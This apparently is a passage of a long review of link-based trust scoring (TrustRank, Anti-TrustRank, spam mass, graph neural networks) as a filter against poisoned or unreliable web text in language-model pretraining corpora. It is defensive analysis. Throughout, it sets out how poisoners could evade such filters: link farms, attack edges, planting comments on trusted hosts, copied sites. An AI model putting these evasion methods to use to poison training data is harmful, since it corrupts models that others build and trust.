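| Attacker's arrangement | Trust of X | Trust of each farm host | Total | Attacker's hosts at 0.3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 farm hosts link to X, X links to nothing | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 3 farm hosts link to X, X links back | 1.30 | 0.37 | 2.41 | 4 |
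| X links to 6 farm hosts, which link only to one another | 0.36 | 0.34 | 2.41 | 7 |
| 1,000 farm hosts link to X, X links back | 1.30 | 0.001 | 2.41 | 1 |

A spammer who wants one high rank would choose the second or fourth arrangement. The third suits a poisoner, who wants as many hosts as possible above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the bound allows at most eight such hosts (2.41/0.3 is just over 8), even if the attacker has a thousand farm hosts instead of six. Another attack edge would raise that limit. If the attacker also planted a comment on C, which has no other links, F's score would rise to 0.79 and the maximum total to 4.46.

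### Hitting time removes the loop

Hopcroft and Sheldon proposed a score that ignores the loop altogether. They call a site's reputation the probability that a surfer, starting from a random jump, reaches the site before the next jump. This probability determines the site's expected hitting time, the average number of steps until the surfer first arrives. Their results imply that

PR(v) = (1 − α)·h(v)/(1 − r(v))

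where h(v) is the reputation of site v and r(v) is the probability that a surfer who leaves v comes back before jumping. The owner of v can raise r(v) by choosing where the site links. With a two-click loop it is 0.7225, which produces the familiar factor of 3.6. The owner can't change h(v) in this way, because the calculation stops when the surfer arrives.

Sybils can still help if the surfer sometimes jumps to them. If a share ρ of all jumps lands on the attacker's sybils, a site with reputation h can raise its reputation to at most (1 − ρ)h + ρ. If jumps are uniform, ρ could be very large. The spam cluster that Common Crawl's crawler found in 2017 linked to 2.5 billion subdomains, more than ten times the number of hosts in the current graph. If jumps go only to vetted seeds, as in TrustRank, ρ is zero and sybils cannot raise the site's reputation.

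In the nine-host web with jumps only to S, X keeps a score of 0.36 whatever link farm the attacker builds. If X links only to one other attacker host, that host gets 0.85 × 0.36 = 0.31, which also passes the threshold of 0.3. The attacker cannot get a third host past the threshold with any arrangement, whereas seven pass under TrustRank. This is an improvement for a corpus filter, but X is still trusted at least as much as C.

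The computation is also manageable. To find the hosts above a threshold, a developer can simulate many surfers starting from the seeds and count how often they reach each host before jumping. Hopcroft and Sheldon showed that the number of walks needed to keep the expected share of misclassified hosts below a given level depends on the threshold, not on the size of the graph. A very low threshold would still require a great many walks.

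### From hosts to documents

These limits apply to trust and to the number of hosts that can pass a threshold, but not to the number of documents. In 2022, Common Crawl's budget for even the most obscure host exceeded the 250 documents that have been enough in poisoning experiments, so a threshold may not prevent poisoning even if it holds the attacker to a single host.

A developer could close part of this gap by letting each host contribute documents in proportion to its trust. The bound on the attacker's share of trust would then also apply to the attacker's share of the corpus. Whether that share would be small enough depends on where the attack edges are.

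Suppose a developer builds a corpus of 10 billion documents with 178 seeds, the number in the AltaVista experiment, and no trust is lost at dead ends. Suppose also that every site on the path from a seed to the attacker has 100 outgoing links and gets no trust from elsewhere. One attack edge from a seed would entitle the attacker to about 480,000 documents. An edge from a site one click from a seed would allow about 4,100, and an edge from a site two clicks away about 35. Eight attack edges at that last distance would be enough for 250 documents. The weighting makes distant edges much less useful, but an attacker could still get enough documents from them because 250 is such a tiny fraction of the corpus.

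Farach-Colton and colleagues point out that a site is very profitable for a spammer to acquire if a trusted site links to it and to few others. A search engine could raise the price of acquiring such sites by having a person watch them. Their theorem assumes that the attacker cannot acquire the trusted sites themselves. An acquired trusted site would receive trust directly from the jumps, and in the example it could hold 1/178 of all trust, enough for 56 million documents.

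Neither the bound nor hitting time applies to poison written directly into a comment on a trusted host such as A, because such poison involves no attack edge.

### Honest groups can look like attackers

The only fact about the attacker's hosts used to derive the bound is that none of them is a seed, so the bound also holds for any group of honest sites without a seed. Together, those sites can have at most 5.7 times the trust that flows in from outside the group. A small-language community whose members link mostly to one another may get as little trust as a link farm.

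In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) found this problem in four defences for social networks: SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp. All four assume that an attacker can create any number of accounts but only a limited number of connections to honest users. The researchers first ran them on an artificial network of two 256-member communities, starting from one trusted member. The four rankings agreed closely on which 256 members came first, largely those in the trusted member's own community, but much less on the order within either community. The defences were in effect detecting communities, and an ordinary community-detection algorithm did about as well.

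To see what this meant for honest users, Viswanath and colleagues took a network of 512 honest members and rewired it step by step into two halves, until only five links connected them. They kept each member's number of connections the same. At each step they attached 256 sybils through 40 random links. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen sybil ranks below a randomly chosen honest member, so guessing would score 0.5. As the halves separated, the accuracy of all four defences fell to nearly 0.5. Across eight real networks, including scientific collaborations and Facebook friendships, accuracy tended to be lower where community structure was stronger (correlation −0.81).

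These networks had at most about 15,000 people each, with mutual connections and a single trusted member. A web filter would have many seeds, so the numbers don't apply to it directly. Viswanath and colleagues suggested giving the algorithm known good or bad members in each community, which is close to what Topical TrustRank does with topics. But the developer must first know which communities exist and find someone who can vet sites in each.

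Farach-Colton and colleagues offer a different correction for the excess trust that collects around a seed. Their method scores every site separately from each of several seeds, keeps each site's lowest score and rescales the results. This can prevent a site from ranking high just because it is close to one seed. But their accuracy guarantee requires random surfers to spread quickly over the whole graph, which is unlikely if the web contains isolated communities. A site also gets a score of zero unless every seed has a path of links to it.

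Detecting link farms by their structure also catches honest groups. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a test that flags groups of pages whose links to one another multiply their incoming score by nearly 1/(1 − α), and they concede that it would flag weblogs that often link to each other.

Attackers can exploit the preference for the seeds' own communities. In another experiment, Viswanath and colleagues moved the links between sybils and honest members closer to the trusted member without changing the number of links. On a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, accuracy fell to 0.5 and then well below it, so the defences ranked sybils above honest students. An attacker on the web could similarly get links close to the likely seeds without seeing the seed list, because a developer who followed the TrustRank researchers' criteria would choose well-known universities, government bodies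 and companies.

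## Tests against hosts labelled as spam

The theory gives an upper limit on how much trust an attacker can collect through a given set of attack edges. It doesn't cover how common attack edges are on the real web, or how many honest sites the seeds fail to reach. Search-engine researchers measured both by having people label sites as spam or normal and comparing the labels with the link scores. They wanted to clean up search results, so several of them labelled mainly prominent sites and counted a method as successful if it pushed spam down the ranking.

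### Spam mostly disappears from the top of the ranking

For the TrustRank experiment on AltaVista's 31 million sites, Gyöngyi examined more than 2,000 sites by hand: 1,250 seed candidates, of which 178 became seeds, and a separate sample of 1,000 sites for testing the scores. To draw the sample, Gyöngyi and colleagues sorted all sites by PageRank, cut the list into 20 buckets that each had 5% of the total PageRank, and took 50 random sites from each bucket. The first bucket held 86 sites, the second 665 and the last five million.

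Of the 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Most of the unusable sites no longer existed, were empty or were aliases of other sites. Gyöngyi also had to leave out 43 sites, mainly East Asian ones, partly because they had no English translation.

The researchers then formed 20 TrustRank buckets, each with as many sites as the corresponding PageRank bucket. The top five TrustRank buckets contained virtually no spam. In PageRank's second bucket, almost 20% of the usable sites were spam, and the share peaked at 50% in the ninth and tenth buckets. Spam sites from PageRank's second bucket fell seven buckets on average under TrustRank, while most good sites stayed in place. TrustRank did less well further down, where 31% of the usable sites in its eleventh bucket were spam.

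*Topical TrustRank* reports a similar test on about 350,000 Swiss sites, for which a Swiss search engine supplied a list of 3,589 spam sites. PageRank put 90 of the listed sites in the top ten of 20 buckets, and TrustRank, with 20,005 seeds from a Swiss web directory, reduced this to 58. That reduction is useful to a search engine, but a corpus builder cares just as much about the bottom ten buckets, where PageRank had already put the other 3,499 spam sites. TrustRank moved the listed sites down by only about 1.3 buckets on average.

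### A cut-off also removes many good sites

A corpus builder who kept only the sites in the top ten TrustRank buckets of the AltaVista experiment would remove about 60% of the spam sites but also 45% of the good ones. According to Gyöngyi and colleagues, 86% of the sampled sites in those buckets were good, compared with 82% of all usable sites in the sample.

In the same experiment, the researchers also compared sites in pairs and counted a mistake whenever a spam site scored at least as high as a good one. Among the 500 sample sites with the highest PageRank, TrustRank avoided mistakes in about 95% of pairs. This result is less impressive than it looks because a pair of two good sites can never produce a mistake. On the full sample, giving every site the same score would therefore avoid mistakes in 70% of pairs.

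Even these results are for the sites where TrustRank works best. A tenth of the sample came from the 751 highest-ranking sites out of 31 million. Gyöngyi and colleagues sampled this way because high-ranking spam does the most harm in search and small sites offer too little evidence for a confident label. A poisoner's new, obscure site belongs to the group they sampled least.

TrustRank provides no information about many of those obscure sites. In the AltaVista data, 43% of sites had no incoming links, so trust could not reach them. The share with no trust may be quite different in Common Crawl's current host graph, which includes many hosts that the crawler knows only from a link on another site. A large seed set doesn't guarantee wide coverage. *Topical TrustRank* also describes a run on 65 million pages that Stanford's WebBase project crawled in January 2001. The seeds were 194,000 pages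 from the Open Directory, and about 80% of the pages still received no trust.

On the same crawl, Wu, Goel and Davison found about eight million pages that TrustRank put in a lower bucket than PageRank did. They checked 148 of them at random, and 30 were spam. When they repeated this for their topical version of TrustRank, 50 of 164 demoted pages were spam. Both shares are far above the 3% that they found in a sample of 500 pages spread across the PageRank buckets, so demoted pages were more likely to be spam. Still, 70% to 80% of the demoted pages in these samples were not spam. A search engine would only rank such pages lower, but a hard cut-off on trust scores could remove them from a pretraining corpus.

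The strictest cut-off keeps only pages that have received any trust. In *Scalable Anti-TrustRank with Qualified Site-level Seeds for Link-based Web Spam Detection*, Whang, Jung and colleagues (2020), a team that included Naver researchers, tested this cut-off on two samples from the crawl of Naver, South Korea's most popular search engine. Ten experts labelled the pages over about three months. The first sample had 797,718 normal pages and 47,301 spam pages.

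With seeds chosen from 4,000 examined pages, this rule caught 99.8% of the spam in the first sample. It also flagged nearly four-fifths of the normal pages, so only 7% of the flagged pages were spam. With 10,000 examined pages, it still flagged more than two-thirds of the normal ones. Whang and colleagues considered this a failure, as anyone running a search engine would. A developer who cared only about keeping out planted text might accept it, but would have to build the corpus from the pages it didn't flag.

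### Gaps in the good core produce false positives

*Link Spam Detection Based on Mass Estimation* (2006), by the three TrustRank researchers and Pavel Berkhin, tests spam mass on a graph from Yahoo's 2004 index, with 73.3 million hosts and 979 million links. Its set of trusted hosts, called the good core, had 504,150 members, compared with 178 for TrustRank. The core combined 16,776 hosts from a small web directory, 55,320 belonging to the US government and 434,045 belonging to educational institutions worldwide, with some overlap. The researchers assumed that 85% of all hosts were good and scaled the core's contribution to match.

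The researchers considered only hosts with at least ten times the PageRank of a host without incoming links. This left 883,328 hosts, or 1.2% of the graph, so the experiment provides no evidence about the other 98.8%, where a poisoner without incoming links would be. In a random sample of 892 of the 883,328 hosts, they found 564 good hosts and 229 spam hosts. They could not judge the other 99, which had disappeared or were mostly in East Asian languages.

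At a relative mass threshold of 0.98, nearly all the flagged hosts were spam, excluding three groups of false positives that the researchers treated as anomalies. As they lowered the threshold, precision (the share of flagged hosts that were spam) fell, to about half at a threshold of zero.

The anomalies were all groups of good hosts that the core covered poorly:

- Several hosts belonged to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, whose many hosts linked heavily to one another.
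- Others were Brazilian blogs, which apparently formed a large community with few links from the core.
- A disproportionate number were Polish. The core had only 12 hosts under .pl, compared with 4,020 under .cz, although Poland has several times the population of the Czech Republic.

To correct the scores of Alibaba's legitimate hosts, the researchers added 12 of the company's main hosts to the core and computed the scores again. The relative mass of the good Alibaba hosts in the sample fell from nearly 1 to around a half or less, while the estimates for other hosts hardly changed. A few well-chosen additions can therefore correct the scores of a whole community with little effect on the rest of the graph. But the researchers knew what to add only because they had looked at the flagged hosts and recognised them as legitimate. A corpus builder who deleted every host above the threshold without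 checking them would not discover the mistake.

The researchers also tested how much the size of the core matters by repeating the calculation with random samples of 10%, 1% and 0.1% of it. Precision declined gradually as the core shrank. A core made up only of Italian educational hosts did worse than the 0.1% sample, even though it had 9,747 hosts and the sample only about 500. A small core drawn from many countries is therefore a better choice than a large one from a single country for a developer with a limited vetting budget. But vetting in many languages is expensive. Garzó, Daróczy and colleagues point out in *Cross-Lingual Web Spam Classification* that labelled spam data existed in English, and that filtering a web domain in another language meant paying people to label more.

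Uneven coverage by topic has a similar effect. In the WebBase run, the 50 pages with the highest TrustRank got most of their trust from seeds filed under Reference, Regional and Games, the topics with the most seeds. On the Swiss data, the topical version of TrustRank with 20 topics reduced the number of spam sites in the top ten buckets from 58 to 42. The best combination of refinements, which included using finer topics and dropping the less trusted half of each topic's seeds, reduced it to 33.

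Wu, Goel and Davison also split the same seeds at random ten times, into groups the same sizes as the topics. These splits left 46 to 74 spam sites in the top buckets, 55 on average, so the gain depended largely on the topics themselves. But the researchers acknowledged that giving small communities more weight also raises the ranking of spam inside them.

The researchers took their seeds from a directory, which is the obvious way to get broad coverage. Of their 20,005 Swiss seeds, 95 were on the search engine's list of spam sites. That is a small number, but each of those sites received trust directly from the random jumps and could pass it on to other spam. The researchers suggest that directory editors may fail to recognise spam, and that a spammer may take over a listed domain after it expires. Checking every seed by hand was not practical at this scale. A developer must therefore choose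 between a short, carefully checked list and a broad list that contains some spam.

### Link scores work better in combination

*Know your Neighbors* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) used trust scores as one of the inputs to a spam classifier. Volunteers had labelled hosts from a crawl of 77.9 million pages in the .uk domain. The ratio of TrustRank to PageRank, which is one minus the relative spam mass, separated spam from normal hosts very well on average, but it produced about 25% false positives when used alone.

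The researchers combined 140 link measures with measures of the text on each host. The text measures included how well a page compresses, which reveals repetition, and how many of its words are popular search terms. They also found that spam hosts tend to be linked with other spam hosts, and normal hosts with other normal hosts, so the predicted labels of a host's neighbours could help correct its own.

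Castillo and Donato also worked on *Link Analysis for Web Spam Detection*, which used link measures alone. In that study, Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues (2007) trained decision trees, which classify a host through a series of yes-or-no questions about its measurements. They used two crawls of the .uk domain, one from 2002 and one from 2006, and added the measures in steps:

| Link measures used | 2002 crawl: spam caught | 2002 crawl: normal hosts flagged | 2006 crawl: spam caught | 2006 crawl: normal hosts flagged |
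|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and patterns of links | 73.2% | 1.5% | 32.3% | 2.4% |
| The same plus PageRank | 76.8% | 1.4% | 35.9% | 2.5% |
| The same plus PageRank and TrustRank | 78.6% | 1.4% | 53.9% | 3.7% |
| All 163 measures | 80.5% | 0.9% | 58.5% | 3.7% |

TrustRank helped little on the 2002 crawl, but on the 2006 crawl it raised the share of spam caught from 36% to 54%. Even with all the measures, the 2006 classifier caught only about 390 of the 674 spam hosts. It also flagged about 180 normal hosts, so nearly a third of the hosts it flagged were normal.

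The large difference between the two crawls partly reflects how people chose and labelled the hosts. For the 2002 crawl, one of the researchers labelled only link spam, and picked many hosts because they had high PageRank, many pages, long names or names with words like "casino" and "mortgage". For the 2006 crawl, more than 20 volunteers labelled hosts drawn mostly at random, and also counted pages stuffed with keywords as spam. The weaker 2006 result is the better guide for a corpus builder, who has to deal with all kinds of hosts, not just conspicuous ones.

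The spam was different too. About 40% of the spam hosts in the 2002 crawl had almost the same number of incoming links, which made them easy to recognise. The 2006 crawl had no such cluster. Average word length had separated spam from normal pages in an earlier study by other researchers, but Castillo and colleagues found almost identical distributions for spam and normal pages. A classifier may therefore learn the habits of the spammers in one crawl and be less useful on the next.

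The usual test hides this problem. Both teams divided the labelled hosts into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth. All the parts came from the same crawl, and hosts from one link farm could end up in both the training and the test data. The spammers had also built their sites before the classifier existed, so they couldn't have changed them in response to it. Spirin and Han write in *Survey on Web Spam Detection* that new kinds of spam keep appearing that previously successful methods can't catch. The tests therefore measure how well a method finds existing spam, which is easier than stopping someone who knows the method and tries to evade it.

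Researchers disagree about how much links add once a classifier uses the text. Becchetti and colleagues write that a classifier using both link and text measures performs substantially better than one using either kind alone. Spirin and Han describe a later study that used stronger learning methods and found that PageRank and other computationally heavy measures of the whole graph added only negligibly to text measures that are quick to compute. The later finding is discouraging for corpus builders, who normally already have a text classifier. But it concerns text that spammers wrote to manipulate search engines, much of it produced by simple programs, and a careful poisoner's text would have fewer signs for a classifier to detect.

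Becchetti and colleagues give an example of spam that a text classifier would miss. A spammer could copy an entire website and change a few links on each page to point to the target. A link farm that looks natural would be more expensive to build and maintain, so a search engine has good reason to check both text and links. A poisoner could copy the same website and change a few sentences without building a link farm, which would leave the link measures much less to detect.

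### Good sites often contain the links to spam

All the host-level tests assume that a host is either good or bad. Becchetti and colleagues list hosts with both legitimate and spam content as one weakness of their approach. Whang and colleagues measured how much this matters, using labels for individual pages as well as for whole sites.

They counted the links of each kind and compared the totals with the average number they got after shuffling the labels at random. These are the results for the first Naver sample:

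| Link | Between pages: actual | Between pages: by chance | Between sites: actual | Between sites: by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to normal | 3,639,884 | 3,500,494 | 56,647 | 57,840 |
| Normal to spam | 2,157 | 208,725 | 17,551 | 11,771 |
| Spam to normal | 73,049 | 207,807 | 4,394 | 11,418 |
| Spam to spam | 214,311 | 12,375 | 4,759 | 2,321 |

Approximate isolation holds between pages but fails between sites. Normal pages linked to spam pages about a hundredth as often as chance would predict. Normal sites, however, linked to spam sites 50% more often than chance would predict, and nearly 80% of the links to spam sites came from normal sites.

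This happens because spammers post messages on legitimate sites, or break into those sites and add pages. Whang and colleagues counted 122,602 links from pages on normal sites to pages on spam sites, and 99% of those links were on spam pages. Another 52,392 links connected spam pages on one normal site to spam pages on another, in which case the spammer might not need a spam site.

This is a serious problem for any filter that uses Common Crawl's host graph, because a hacked page inherits its host's trust and passes it on, as the planted comment did in the nine-host web. The sample comes from one Korean search engine, so the proportions elsewhere may differ, but spammers can post on open sites and break into weakly protected ones anywhere.

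Whang and colleagues responded by spreading distrust between pages but choosing the spam seeds by site. An expert can often judge a spam site from a few of its pages and then label the rest at once. To decide which sites the experts should see first, the researchers trained a classifier on about 10% of the sites, using 16 measures such as the number of links within a site and how evenly outside links are spread over its pages. They labelled hacked sites as spam during training so that the experts would also find spam pages on legitimate sites. The spam pages the experts identified became the seeds for Anti-TrustRank, and the researchers flagged every page with a distrust score above zero.

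The choice of seeds made a large difference. In the first sample, when the experts examined the 4,000 pages with the highest PageRank, Anti-TrustRank found 30% of the spam. When they examined 4,000 pages chosen by the new method, it found 70%, and with 10,000 pages it found 82%. About 97% of the pages it flagged were spam. In the second sample, the new method found 53% of the spam with 4,000 pages and 83% with 10,000. Judged by precision, this is the most encouraging result for a corpus builder, because the method removes few good pages. It can also delete a hacked page without deleting the rest of the site.

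It does depend on a page-level graph, which Common Crawl doesn't publish the way it publishes its host graph. Whang and colleagues' fastest algorithm processed 1.2 billion links in 163 minutes on 64 machines. By Nagel's count, an average monthly crawl contains more than 400 times as many links.

Even the best run on the first sample left 8,453 of the 47,301 spam pages without any distrust, although spammers tend to link their pages closely together. Distrust spreads from page to page through such links, which a poisoner's pages don't need.

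## Tests against sources rated for credibility

A website can publish false claims without taking part in link spam, so tests against spam labels don't show whether links identify unreliable sources. Researchers have therefore compared links with ratings from fact-checkers and with the accuracy of the facts on each site. These comparisons matter most for poisoning that plants false claims for a model to repeat, and less for attacks that use a trigger phrase, because the poisoned documents in those attacks need not contain any claim that a fact-checker would dispute.

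### Popular sites are not always accurate

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google proposed rating sites by the accuracy of their factual statements instead of by their links. They used 16 extraction programs to collect 2.8 billion statements from more than two billion pages. Each statement had a subject, a property and a value, such as Barack Obama, nationality, USA. A statistical model then estimated which statements were true, how accurate each site was and how often each program misread a page. The model revised these estimates in several rounds because they depend on one another. A site's accuracy depends on whether its statements are true, and a statement is more likely to be true if accurate sites make it. The researchers had enough statements to rate 5.6 million of 26 million sites.

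Among 2,000 randomly chosen sites, accuracy and PageRank were almost unrelated. The researchers manually checked 100 sites with an estimated accuracy above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of sites by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

A filter based on PageRank would therefore keep the gossip and lose many accurate sites. The same may not hold for TrustRank, which starts from vetted sites. The accuracy score wouldn't be a safe replacement either, since an attacker could copy hundreds of correct facts from an encyclopedia and add one false claim. Dong and colleagues list detecting copied content at web scale among their unsolved problems.

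### Spreading reliability ratings along links

Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, tested something much closer to TrustRank. They built a graph of 17,057 English-language news sources from 103 million articles that Common Crawl had collected in four months between 2019 and 2022. Each link has a weight w(u, v), which is the share of u's links that lead to v. A source that raters consider reliable starts with a value r of 1, an unreliable one with −1 and any other with 0. One of their scores is

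ρ(v) = r(v) + γ · Σ w(u, v) · ρ(u)

where the sum runs over all sources u that link to v and γ is a constant below 1. Apart from the scale and the link weights, this is TrustRank with bad seeds added. The bad seeds spread negative trust forward, to the sites they link to, whereas Anti-TrustRank spreads distrust backward.

The researchers hid a fifth of the labels at a time, computed scores from the rest and classified a hidden source as reliable if its score was above zero. They tested 1,630 reliable and 166 unreliable sources. In their best method, sources also receive credit from the sources they link to. It classified 94% of sources correctly, compared with 91% if every source were called reliable. It caught 62% of the unreliable sources, and 70% of the sources it flagged were unreliable.

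On a smaller set of 400 sources, where "unreliable" included sources with a mixed record, every source the method flagged was unreliable, but it caught just 39% of the unreliable sources. Burdisso and colleagues then combined it with an older classifier that used text and audience data, and flagged a source if either method did. This raised the share caught to 68%, but about a third of the flagged sources were now reliable.

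The graph contained two-thirds of the sources labeled reliable, but only 12% of those labeled unreliable. The other 88% of unreliable sources had no English articles in those four months of news crawls, so the method could not rate them.

The scores worked best when γ in the formula above was between 0.15 and 0.3, compared with the usual 0.85 in PageRank. At 0.2, a rating keeps at most 4% of its original weight after two links. This suggests that a source's immediate neighbours are somewhat useful for judging its reliability, but more distant ones add little. That is discouraging for a filter that would have to spread a few thousand ratings across hundreds of millions of hosts.

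The researchers also compared their ranking with scores that journalists at the rating company NewsGuard had given to 85 sources. They report a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order. That calculation included the labels of the 85 sources, and without them the correlation was 0.67. The correlation for PageRank, which ranks sources by popularity and uses no labels, was 0.54. Popularity therefore seems to be a better guide among established news sources than on the web as a whole.

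Negative trust that flows forward also gives attackers a new way to lower an honest site's score, by linking to it. If γ is 0.2 and a known unreliable site points all its links at one honest site, the honest site loses 0.2. A reliable site that gives it 1% of its links adds only 0.002, so offsetting the loss takes a hundred such sites. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (Carragher, Williams and Carley, 2024) avoids this by not penalizing sites for incoming links, over which their owners have little control.

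### Trust leaks from reliable news to unreliable news

Carragher and colleagues wanted to lower the search ranking of unreliable news sites without affecting reliable ones. They used Common Crawl's domain graph, which then had 93.9 million domains and 1.6 billion edges, and reliability labels for about 3,200 news sites.

As a comparison, they ran PageRank with jumps only to reliable news sites, which is TrustRank with news seeds. The score of those sites rose 646-fold on average, mostly because they were the seeds. But the score of unreliable news sites also rose, to 4.7 times its ordinary level. A few well-linked sites may account for much of that average, but a typical domain must lose score when 2,000 seeds receive all the jumps normally spread across 94 million domains. The unreliable news sites gained because they were close to the reliable ones in the link graph. Newspapers link to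 other publications to quote or criticise them, and both kinds of link count as endorsements. A corpus filter with news seeds could therefore rank unreliable news above honest sites on other subjects.

The researchers proposed finding link schemes, which are sites that place huge numbers of links to raise the rank of other sites, and deleting their links. They started with domains that linked to at least 200 known unreliable sites and used Anti-TrustRank to find more. After they deleted these domains' links, the PageRank of unreliable news sites fell by 10% on average and that of reliable ones by 2%. That difference might be useful for a search engine, but it would do little for a corpus builder, because a site that keeps 90% of its PageRank would usually stay on the same side of a threshold.

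The deletion also affected sites that had nothing to do with misinformation. About 1.3 million domains lost more than 20% of their PageRank. The researchers looked up the categories of some 3,200 prominent domains that had lost at least half of their PageRank. These included 172 sites about law and government and 89 belonging to universities or colleges, but only 14 gambling sites. Link schemes may link to respectable institutions as camouflage, and their scores fall when those links are deleted.

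Anti-TrustRank wrongly placed wikipedia.org among the ten domains with the highest distrust scores. Of the other nine, seven were link-selling or similar services and two were the blogging platforms blogspot.com and wordpress.com. Wikipedia tags its outgoing links so that search engines won't count them, but Common Crawl's public graph doesn't record the tag. Anyone who spreads distrust scores over that graph would need to exempt Wikipedia by hand.

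### Learned models replace the fixed formula

TrustRank applies the same rule to every link. A graph neural network instead learns from labelled examples how to combine information from neighbouring sites. It describes each site v by a list of numbers h(v), which may come from the site's text, its link counts or a random draw. In a common design, the graph convolutional network, each round replaces this list with

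h′(v) = σ(W · Σ c(u, v) · h(u))

The sum runs over v and its neighbours, and c(u, v) gives less weight to neighbours with many links. The table of weights W is learned in training, and σ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. After two or three rounds, a final step converts the list into a rating.

TrustRank is nearly a special case of the learned version. In TrustRank, each list has a single number, the constant 0.85 replaces the learned weights, σ leaves its input unchanged, and the seeds receive fresh trust in each round. The learned version can treat a link from a casino directory differently from a link from a university, if the difference matters in the training data. A graph attention network (GAT) also learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

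The same three researchers, Carragher, Williams and Carley, tried this in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024). They took 3,211 labelled news sites and added, for each one, the ten domains that linked to it most and the ten it linked to most. They also bought data such as the number of links from .edu domains. Their best model using the graph classified 84% of sites correctly, compared with 83.5% for the best model that ignored the graph and 63% for labelling every site reliable. The graph helped more with unreliable sites, raising the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of those sites caught, from 0.76 to 0.82.

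Outgoing links were more informative than incoming ones in most of Carragher and colleagues' experiments, although Burdisso and colleagues found the opposite with fixed formulas. Carragher and colleagues suggest that outgoing links reveal the intentions of a site's owner, who chooses them. They also note that ten domains cover a larger share of a site's outgoing links than of its incoming ones. Either way, a filter that relies on outgoing links is easy to manipulate, since an attacker can link to the same sites as a respectable newspaper.

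Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, tested how much the learning itself contributes to sorting news sites into reliable, questionable and unreliable. Their network connects sites that people share in the same Telegram chats instead of using hyperlinks, but the problem is similar. A simple network classifier was right 38% of the time, barely better than the 36% of random guessing. A graph neural network that also used posting patterns reached 53%. Posting patterns alone gave 47%, so the network of chats added six percentage points.

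### Links and text on the Common Crawl graph

Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, *CrediBench*. They built eight monthly graphs from Common Crawl, a web archive that many language-model developers also use. Each graph has more than 40 million domains, about a billion links and over 100 gigabytes of text. The team studied the graphs for October, November and December 2024.

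The tests used two sets of labels. The first contains 11,520 news domains, each with a credibility score between 0 and 1 that combines the judgments of six expert sources. The second contains 662,575 domains labeled reliable or unreliable. About 650,000 of these come from collections built to detect phishing, in which fake sites trick people into revealing passwords or other private data. The results on this set therefore mostly show how well a model can tell phishing sites from legitimate ones.

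For the model that used only links, a GAT, the researchers gave each domain random starting numbers, so the links were its only source of information. The text models used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize the content of a text. These are the best results for the December graph:

| Information used | Accuracy on reliable/unreliable labels | Average error on expert scores | Largest error on expert scores |
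|---|---|---|---|
| None (same answer for every domain) | 53.0% | 0.167 | 0.546 |
| Links | 68.9% | 0.128 | 0.763 |
| Text | 72.8% | 0.118 | 0.506 |
| Links and text | 83.6% | 0.111 | 0.611 |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 85.0% | 0.107 | 0.515 |

On the reliable/unreliable labels, links and text together score more than ten percentage points higher than the better of the two alone. This is the strongest evidence for using links at all. Text's advantage over links is less certain because it depends on the embedding model. One large model from OpenAI reached only 61% on these labels, less than links alone, although it did best on the expert scores.

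The link model's largest errors are a reason not to rely on links alone. On at least one domain, it missed the expert score by 0.763, which is more than the largest error from giving every domain the average score. Kondrup and colleagues suspect that domains with few links cause such errors. An attacker may look for these domains.

Before training, the researchers also removed every domain with fewer than three links, reasoning that such domains seldom matter in searches. The tests therefore provide no evidence about a poisoner's new site with few links, and neither does the spam mass experiment.

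Even 85% accuracy would be low for an automatic filter. If the same error rate applied to all 45 million domains in the December graph, the model would misclassify nearly seven million of them.

Performance also depended heavily on the type of label. A model that used both links and text but trained only on misinformation labels classified 47% of the full test set correctly, which is worse than giving every domain the same answer. The model had only a few thousand training labels, and most of the test domains came from phishing collections. But a developer who trained a filter on lists of unreliable news sites would face a similar problem with poison, which may resemble neither misinformation nor phishing.

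The link-only model also became outdated within a month. Trained on October's graph, it was right 73% of the time on October's domains but only 47.5% on November's. The accuracy of a model trained on November's graph fell from 74% to 54% in December. With text added, accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points. The researchers attribute the difference to changes in the graph, where only about half of the links survive from one month to the next. The random starting numbers may also have contributed, if the researchers drew new ones for each graph. PageRank and TrustRank have no learned weights to become outdated, and a developer can recompute them on the new graph.

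### What learned models gain and lose

Learned models are much more adaptable than fixed formulas because they can combine links with text and use several kinds of connections at once. *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (Williams, Carragher and Carley, 2024) added social-media data to the web graph, and its model greatly outperformed competing systems at finding unreliable sites that nobody had labelled yet.

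But learned models don't have TrustRank's limit on what an attacker can gain from fake sites. The labels shape a network's weights during training, but a site can get a good rating without a path from a labelled site. An attacker could in principle copy the neighbourhood of a reliable site, out to the three clicks that the *CrediBench* network covers, and get roughly the same link-based rating as the original. Cheng and Friedman proved that every score that depends only on the pattern of links has this weakness. Adding text doesn't remove the weakness, because the attacker can copy the text too.

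Learned models are also harder to correct. The spam mass researchers corrected the scores of Alibaba's hosts by adding 12 hosts to the good core. A neural network's ratings depend on thousands of weights, and retraining it to fix one community may change its ratings elsewhere. Outsiders may also be unable to reproduce the network. Kondrup and colleagues tried Carragher and colleagues' approach as a comparison, but some of its inputs come from a commercial provider. Using only the inputs they could compute from their own data, they got 50% accuracy.

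Both kinds of method depend on labels, and reliability labels quickly become outdated. In 2019, the owners of YourNewsWire, a site that fact-checkers had repeatedly criticised, renamed it NewsPunch and moved it to a new domain. Carragher and colleagues found that more than half of the domains on unmaintained lists published between 2017 and 2019 were dead. Geographic bias in the labels also carries over to the results. When the researchers used their mostly American list to search for new unreliable sites, about 80% of those they found were American. They excluded news sites with fewer than 10,000 incoming links, partly to remove dead domains, but this also removed more than 500 live ones.

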